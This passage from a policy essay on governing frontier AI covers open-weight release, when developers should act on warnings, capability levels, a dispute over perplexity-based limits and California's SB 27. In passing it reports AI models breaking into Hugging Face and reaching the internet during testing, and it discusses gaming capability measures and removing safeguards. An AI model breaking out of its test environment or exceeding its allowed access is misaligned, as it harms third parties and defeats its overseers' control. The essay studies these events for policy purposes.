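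Many countries have few legal tools before this point. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU. They found that prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

### Publishing the weights

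A year later, the developer publishes Heron's weights. Outsiders benefit because they can study the model, adapt it and run it privately, as Hugging Face did with another open-weight model when it investigated the July break-in.

But the developer loses most of its ways to correct a mistake. It can't filter requests, vet users or shut Heron down on other people's computers. It also can no longer see how most people use the model, so it has worse evidence of what needs correcting.

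The Commission's powers include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could make the developer remove Heron from its website, but it wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. If 5,000 people had downloaded Heron and 99% of them deleted it, 50 copies would remain, and any of their owners could share the model again.

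The code's security commitment ends when a model's weights become public, which makes sense because nobody needs to steal them any more. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model (Commitment 6). Publishing Heron's weights therefore releases every other signatory from the duty to secure models less capable than Heron. The rationale is that a thief would gain little by stealing those models, but this may not hold for one that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

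The American rules differ on whether publishing a model's weights requires a new report. Under the FRONTIER Act, publication can count as a "substantial modification" (section 2(20)), which would require a new public report. SB 53 also requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but leaves the developer to explain how it decides what qualifies. Heron's developer could argue that the model was already on sale and that publishing its weights doesn't modify it.

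Several tools still work after publication. Any filtering of the training data offers some protection. Anyone can test Heron and warn potential victims about what it can do. Police can pursue people who use it to commit crimes, and websites can remove copies. The code also suggests looking for signs of misuse in software repositories, known malware and public forums (Measure 3.5).

All of these are weaker than waiting before publishing the weights. The code lists holding back the weights at first as an example of a safety measure (Measure 5.1), and a year of customer use gives the developer much better evidence than it had at release. But those customers used Heron with its filters on, so before publishing the weights, the developer should also test what Heron can do after an expert has tried to remove its safeguards.

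### When to act on a warning

With each model, developers face their own version of the evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe for legislators.

Suppose a quick test during training suggests that Heron may have learned to help make a dangerous toxin. Removing the relevant data and repeating part of the training would cost $20 million. After release, the same repair would cost $500 million in retraining and lost sales. If the developer would otherwise have to fix a real problem after release, the early repair saves money on average when the warning has more than a 4% chance of being right (20 ÷ 500 = 0.04), even ignoring any harm in the meantime.

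A developer can therefore have good reason to act on a warning that is probably wrong. An official will find it much harder to force a company to act on one, because the company can challenge the order on the grounds that the evidence is weak. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would rarely help during training, because officials will seldom have evidence at that stage that a catastrophe is imminent.

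Early rules are therefore easier to justify when they require precautions that are easy to take for every model, such as isolated test environments and secure weights, because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous. Officials can save more disruptive remedies, such as withdrawing a model, for later, when the evidence is better. But late checks can't replace early ones, because some harm happens before release and nobody can recall published weights.

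### Where each tool applies

This table covers the EU and US rules in December 2026. The law column includes California's requirement that developers follow their published safety frameworks, although developers choose most of the measures in them. The standards column includes only documents aimed at frontier models or the data centres that hold them.

| Point | Technical measures | Law | Technical standards | Code of practice | Outside tests and audits |
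|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Voluntary | Required: notice to the Commission, and a security plan in California | Voluntary: draft guidance on data centres | Voluntary: quick tests | Voluntary, and rare |
| Internal use | Voluntary | Required in California: risk summaries. Disputed in the EU | Voluntary: draft guidance on data centres | Voluntary: use only if risks are acceptable | Voluntary |
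| Release | Required in the EU, voluntary in the US | Required: risk assessment in the EU, and a public report in California | Voluntary: draft guidance on data centres | Voluntary: full assessment and report | Voluntary |
| Use by customers | Required in the EU, voluntary in the US | Required: incident reports | Voluntary: draft guidance on data centres | Voluntary: monitoring and updated reports | Voluntary |
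| Published weights | Absent, except for what the developer built in | Required: incident reports, but no way to recall copies | Absent | Voluntary: monitoring, but no security | Voluntary, and open to anyone |

Illinois is the main exception in the last column. Its yearly audit isn't tied to any of the five points and could miss a model that employees started using in February and replaced in September. The FRONTIER Act would fill much of the internal-use row for the largest developers. It would do little about published weights, because an order to the developer doesn't delete anyone else's copy.

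## Which tools fit as AI systems become more capable?

Testers could still understand the imaginary Heron model, and its developer had weeks to act on a warning. Testers may not understand later systems, and developers may have less time to respond. The tools face different problems at three levels of capability: when systems can help people do serious harm, when they can do most AI research themselves, and when they exceed human ability in most fields. The levels can overlap, since a model may be better than any human at finding software flaws long before it can run a research programme.

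### What each level demands

AISI's Zero Energy test showed that models have already reached the first level in hacking. The most important of the six criteria here is whom a tool binds, because if nine developers of capable models filter dangerous requests and a tenth doesn't, attackers will use the tenth developer's model.

Codes of practice are weak here because they cover only developers that sign them, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the EU code's list of signatories. A law can cover every developer that sells in a large market, but it can't recall published weights. Filters and vetting still work for closed models, and outside testers can measure dangerous skills directly.

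The second level may not be far away. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. (The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.)

At this level the speed of revision matters most. If automation tripled the pace of progress, a yearly audit would have to cover as much change as now happens in three years. A European standard that took six years to develop, which is the average, would arrive after eighteen years' worth of change at the current pace. Laws could keep up only if they let officials adjust the numbers in them without a new vote. Technical measures could probably keep up because AI systems can help build them, but someone would then have to check an AI's work on the safeguards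 meant to contain it.

Evidence is also harder to get, because the research happens inside the company. Anthropic proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It also proposes that embedded evaluators verify the figures.

For systems beyond human ability in most fields, the most important question is what could go wrong even if everyone complied. Testers would struggle to write hard enough tasks or judge the answers. Fines would be much less effective, because a company might be unable to undo the harm or even survive it. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, concede that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

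| Level | Criterion that matters most | Tools that still meet it | Tools that struggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people do serious harm | Whom the tool binds | Laws with broad scope | Codes that some developers don't sign |
| Does most AI research | How quickly its writers can revise it | Technical measures, continuous audits, laws with adjustable limits | Standards, yearly audits, laws with fixed numbers |
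| Exceeds humans in most fields | What could go wrong even if everyone complied | Legal limits on what developers may build, if outsiders can verify them | Tests of the finished model, penalties after the harm |

The last row depends on whether such limits can be verified. That would probably take the highest level of audit and chip-based checks, and neither is ready.

### Acting before the evidence is in

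The evidence dilemma that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe gets worse at each level. Legislators who act early may lock in a bad rule. For example, California and New York adopted compute thresholds after *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* questioned the assumption behind them, and changing the thresholds may take new legislation.

Waiting has also become riskier, because if AI systems began to automate AI research, the most important changes could happen between two legislative sessions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California will need a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the work of building better AI.

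One partial solution is to write a rule now that tightens only when models reach a measured level of capability. For example, a law could require ordinary security until a model can carry out a month of AI research without help, and then require outside approval before the developer uses it for research.

Such a rule needs several things to work:

- The measure has to rise with the danger, and developers mustn't be able to hold it down cheaply.
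- Someone other than the developer has to take or check the measurement.
- The rule has to state what safeguards would let the developer continue. Otherwise it is a ban with no clear end, and pressure to abandon it will grow.
- Breaking the rule has to cost more than delaying the model.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was a rule of this kind, but its tests were often inconclusive and nobody could penalise the company for rewriting it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would carry penalties, but only once a catastrophe was imminent.

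The trigger also has to leave developers enough time to respond before a model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a capability score rises by two points a month, and a developer needs three months to test a model and install new safeguards. The trigger then has to be at least six points below the dangerous level. If automation doubles the pace to four points a month, the margin has to be at least twelve points, and a trigger fixed at six would come too late. It would be better to define the margin in months and recalculate the trigger as progress speeds up.

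### The argument over perplexity

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers should track perplexity as a measure for such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining and before later training.

Suppose a model reads four tokens and, before each one appears, gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these probabilities is 1/64. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, so it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 here.

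OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

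Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross the first limit until people had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea and proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

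Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. The main reason is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to reason and solve problems. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

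| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason. A cap on loss alone would therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have done little to restrain OpenAI in that time.

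Developers can also change a model's average loss per token, without making the model more or less dangerous, by dividing text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 1.0. The one that splits it into 125 tokens has an average of 0.8 and looks much more advanced. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that this would put Anthropic's models closer to a shared limit, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, since loss can be measured per character instead.

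Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity with almost no effect on the abilities the developer cares about. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't compare or check the numbers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators.

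A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If this holds for closed models, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for closed models, especially if a cap made developers put all their effort into other kinds of training.

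The two companies partly agree, because Pachocki also wanted "other measurements" and Kaplan also wants shared ones. Perplexity seems useful as an early warning, since it may improve before anyone knows which new skills a model has, but it is a poor choice as the only limit. Whatever the measure, an agreement that developers write and check themselves is a voluntary code, with the weaknesses that made Anthropic abandon its commitment to pause.

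### What companies have done without being forced

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, although no law required it to. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning after its models broke into Hugging Face, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one had reached the internet. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that the second pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

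These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will stop briefly after an obvious failure. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for six months because of a forecast, or that it would wait for a competitor's safeguards as well as its own. OpenAI decided when to stop and restart. The first pause didn't prevent the failure that led to the second.

Anthropic has since gone further in one respect, acting without a specific security incident. It put off pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both steps are voluntary, and a delay of about six weeks may be too short for a competitor to overtake the company.

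A longer slowdown would be easier if the leading developers agreed to it, but American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

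Public statements of support seem very different from a secret deal to raise prices. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because the companies' lawyers will want to avoid anything that looks like a joint promise to release less. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

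Each company could adopt the same limit on its own, which is legally safer than an agreement but gives it less assurance that the others will keep to theirs. A law that sets the limit would mostly avoid the legal risk, because a company that slows down to obey a law hasn't made a deal with its competitors.

### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill of this kind on 7 December 2026. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, targets the second level of capability. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations.

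*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits in the bill that would start on 1 April 2027. The first is a cap on the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The second is a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights. During the wait, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to speed up frontier research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

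The wait would matter more as research sped up. If each model took a year to build with the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter. If each took 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle four times as long. (In practice the effect would be smaller, because the developer could keep working with older models.)

Under California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the bill's caps every quarter, which is much faster than passing a new law. From July 2027, the office could also impose other limits on the pace of progress or require a minimum share of computing for safety. It would first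 have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

Some of the most detailed objections come from the bill's supporters. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of its sponsors, call for it to pass but identify several weaknesses:

- The limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. As methods improve, developers could do their research with new models just below that line, and these may already be better than the larger, older models that a wait of several months would allow.
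- Developers could choose how to count their computing power and which chips to assign to research, so they could make the reported share look smaller.
- Outside verification of the monthly reports wouldn't start until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.
- Startups could do research with a large developer's newest models, and the results might find their way back to that developer.
- The bill may come too late. One of the group's forecasters thinks AI is as likely as not to reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher by May 2027.

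The late start for verification is the most serious of these problems, because the developers with the most to gain from cheating would report on themselves for a year and a half. It may also be the easiest to fix, since METR's team is already working inside Anthropic.

A cap on the share of computing power that a developer can use for research also doesn't limit the total. If a developer has to cut research from 60% of its computing to 40% but then buys 50% more chips, it has as much computing for research as before (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6). Research would still be smaller than without the cap, but the company with the most chips would keep its advantage. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon has doubts about caps of this kind but supports other parts of the bill.

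Opponents can also object that SB 27 gives a state emergency office the power to decide how fast a major technology develops. Mowshowitz supports the bill now, but would have rejected a similar one a year ago for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, because the office has barely begun to handle incident reports under SB 53, and applying SB 27 would be much harder.

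### Four positions and what would support them

The best argument for transparency first is that nobody yet knows where to set a limit. The perplexity dispute shows how disclosure can help. Within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its figures, Anthropic had published its own, critics had found serious flaws in the measure, and Ivanov had estimated how much a cap might achieve. If officials had written a perplexity limit into law in October, they would have done so without this information. Transparency is also easy to reverse if it proves unnecessary. The case for transparency first would be stronger if published figures led developers or officials to change their plans before anyone was harmed, and weaker if developers kept publishing alarming figures and carried on as before.

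Supporters of mandatory audits reply that disclosure is only as reliable as the company's account. METR, for example, had to read a private version of Anthropic's report to learn how close AI was to doubling the speed of the company's research. Limits on computing power or internal use would also need this kind of checking, so audits are useful whether or not stricter rules follow. According to Mowshowitz, another California bill introduced on 7 December, AB 1, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes the evaluators as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies.

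The case for audits would be stronger if evaluators regularly found important problems that companies had missed or left out, and the companies then fixed them. If two competent teams examined the same developer and reached opposite conclusions about its main risks, it would be too early to base major decisions on such audits.

Competition is the main reason to want government-set limits. Audits can show that a developer is moving too fast, but the developer may already know this and be afraid to slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports SB 27, argues that companies skip basic safety practices because they are "not willing to risk falling behind" (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for limits, and antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to agree on any themselves.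 The case for government-set limits would be stronger if AI's share of research rose rapidly while monitoring got worse, or if a developer ended a pause before its safeguards were ready because a competitor hadn't stopped.

Disclosure can help competitors and attackers, weak audits can create false confidence, and badly designed limits can push research towards methods or developers that are harder to watch. Slowing down the most careful companies may let others catch up, and it would delay benefits, including the better defences against cyberattacks that Altman and Brockman cite as a reason to keep building. Existing law can already punish some failures. White reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the company didn't adequately secure and monitor its models during testing.

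This position would look much stronger if progress slowed without new rules, if lawsuits like Bonta's made developers more careful, or if developers outside the rules took the lead as soon as the limits began. But a lawsuit requires a victim and a company that can still pay, so it would work better after another incident like the Hugging Face one than against a system that nobody can shut down.
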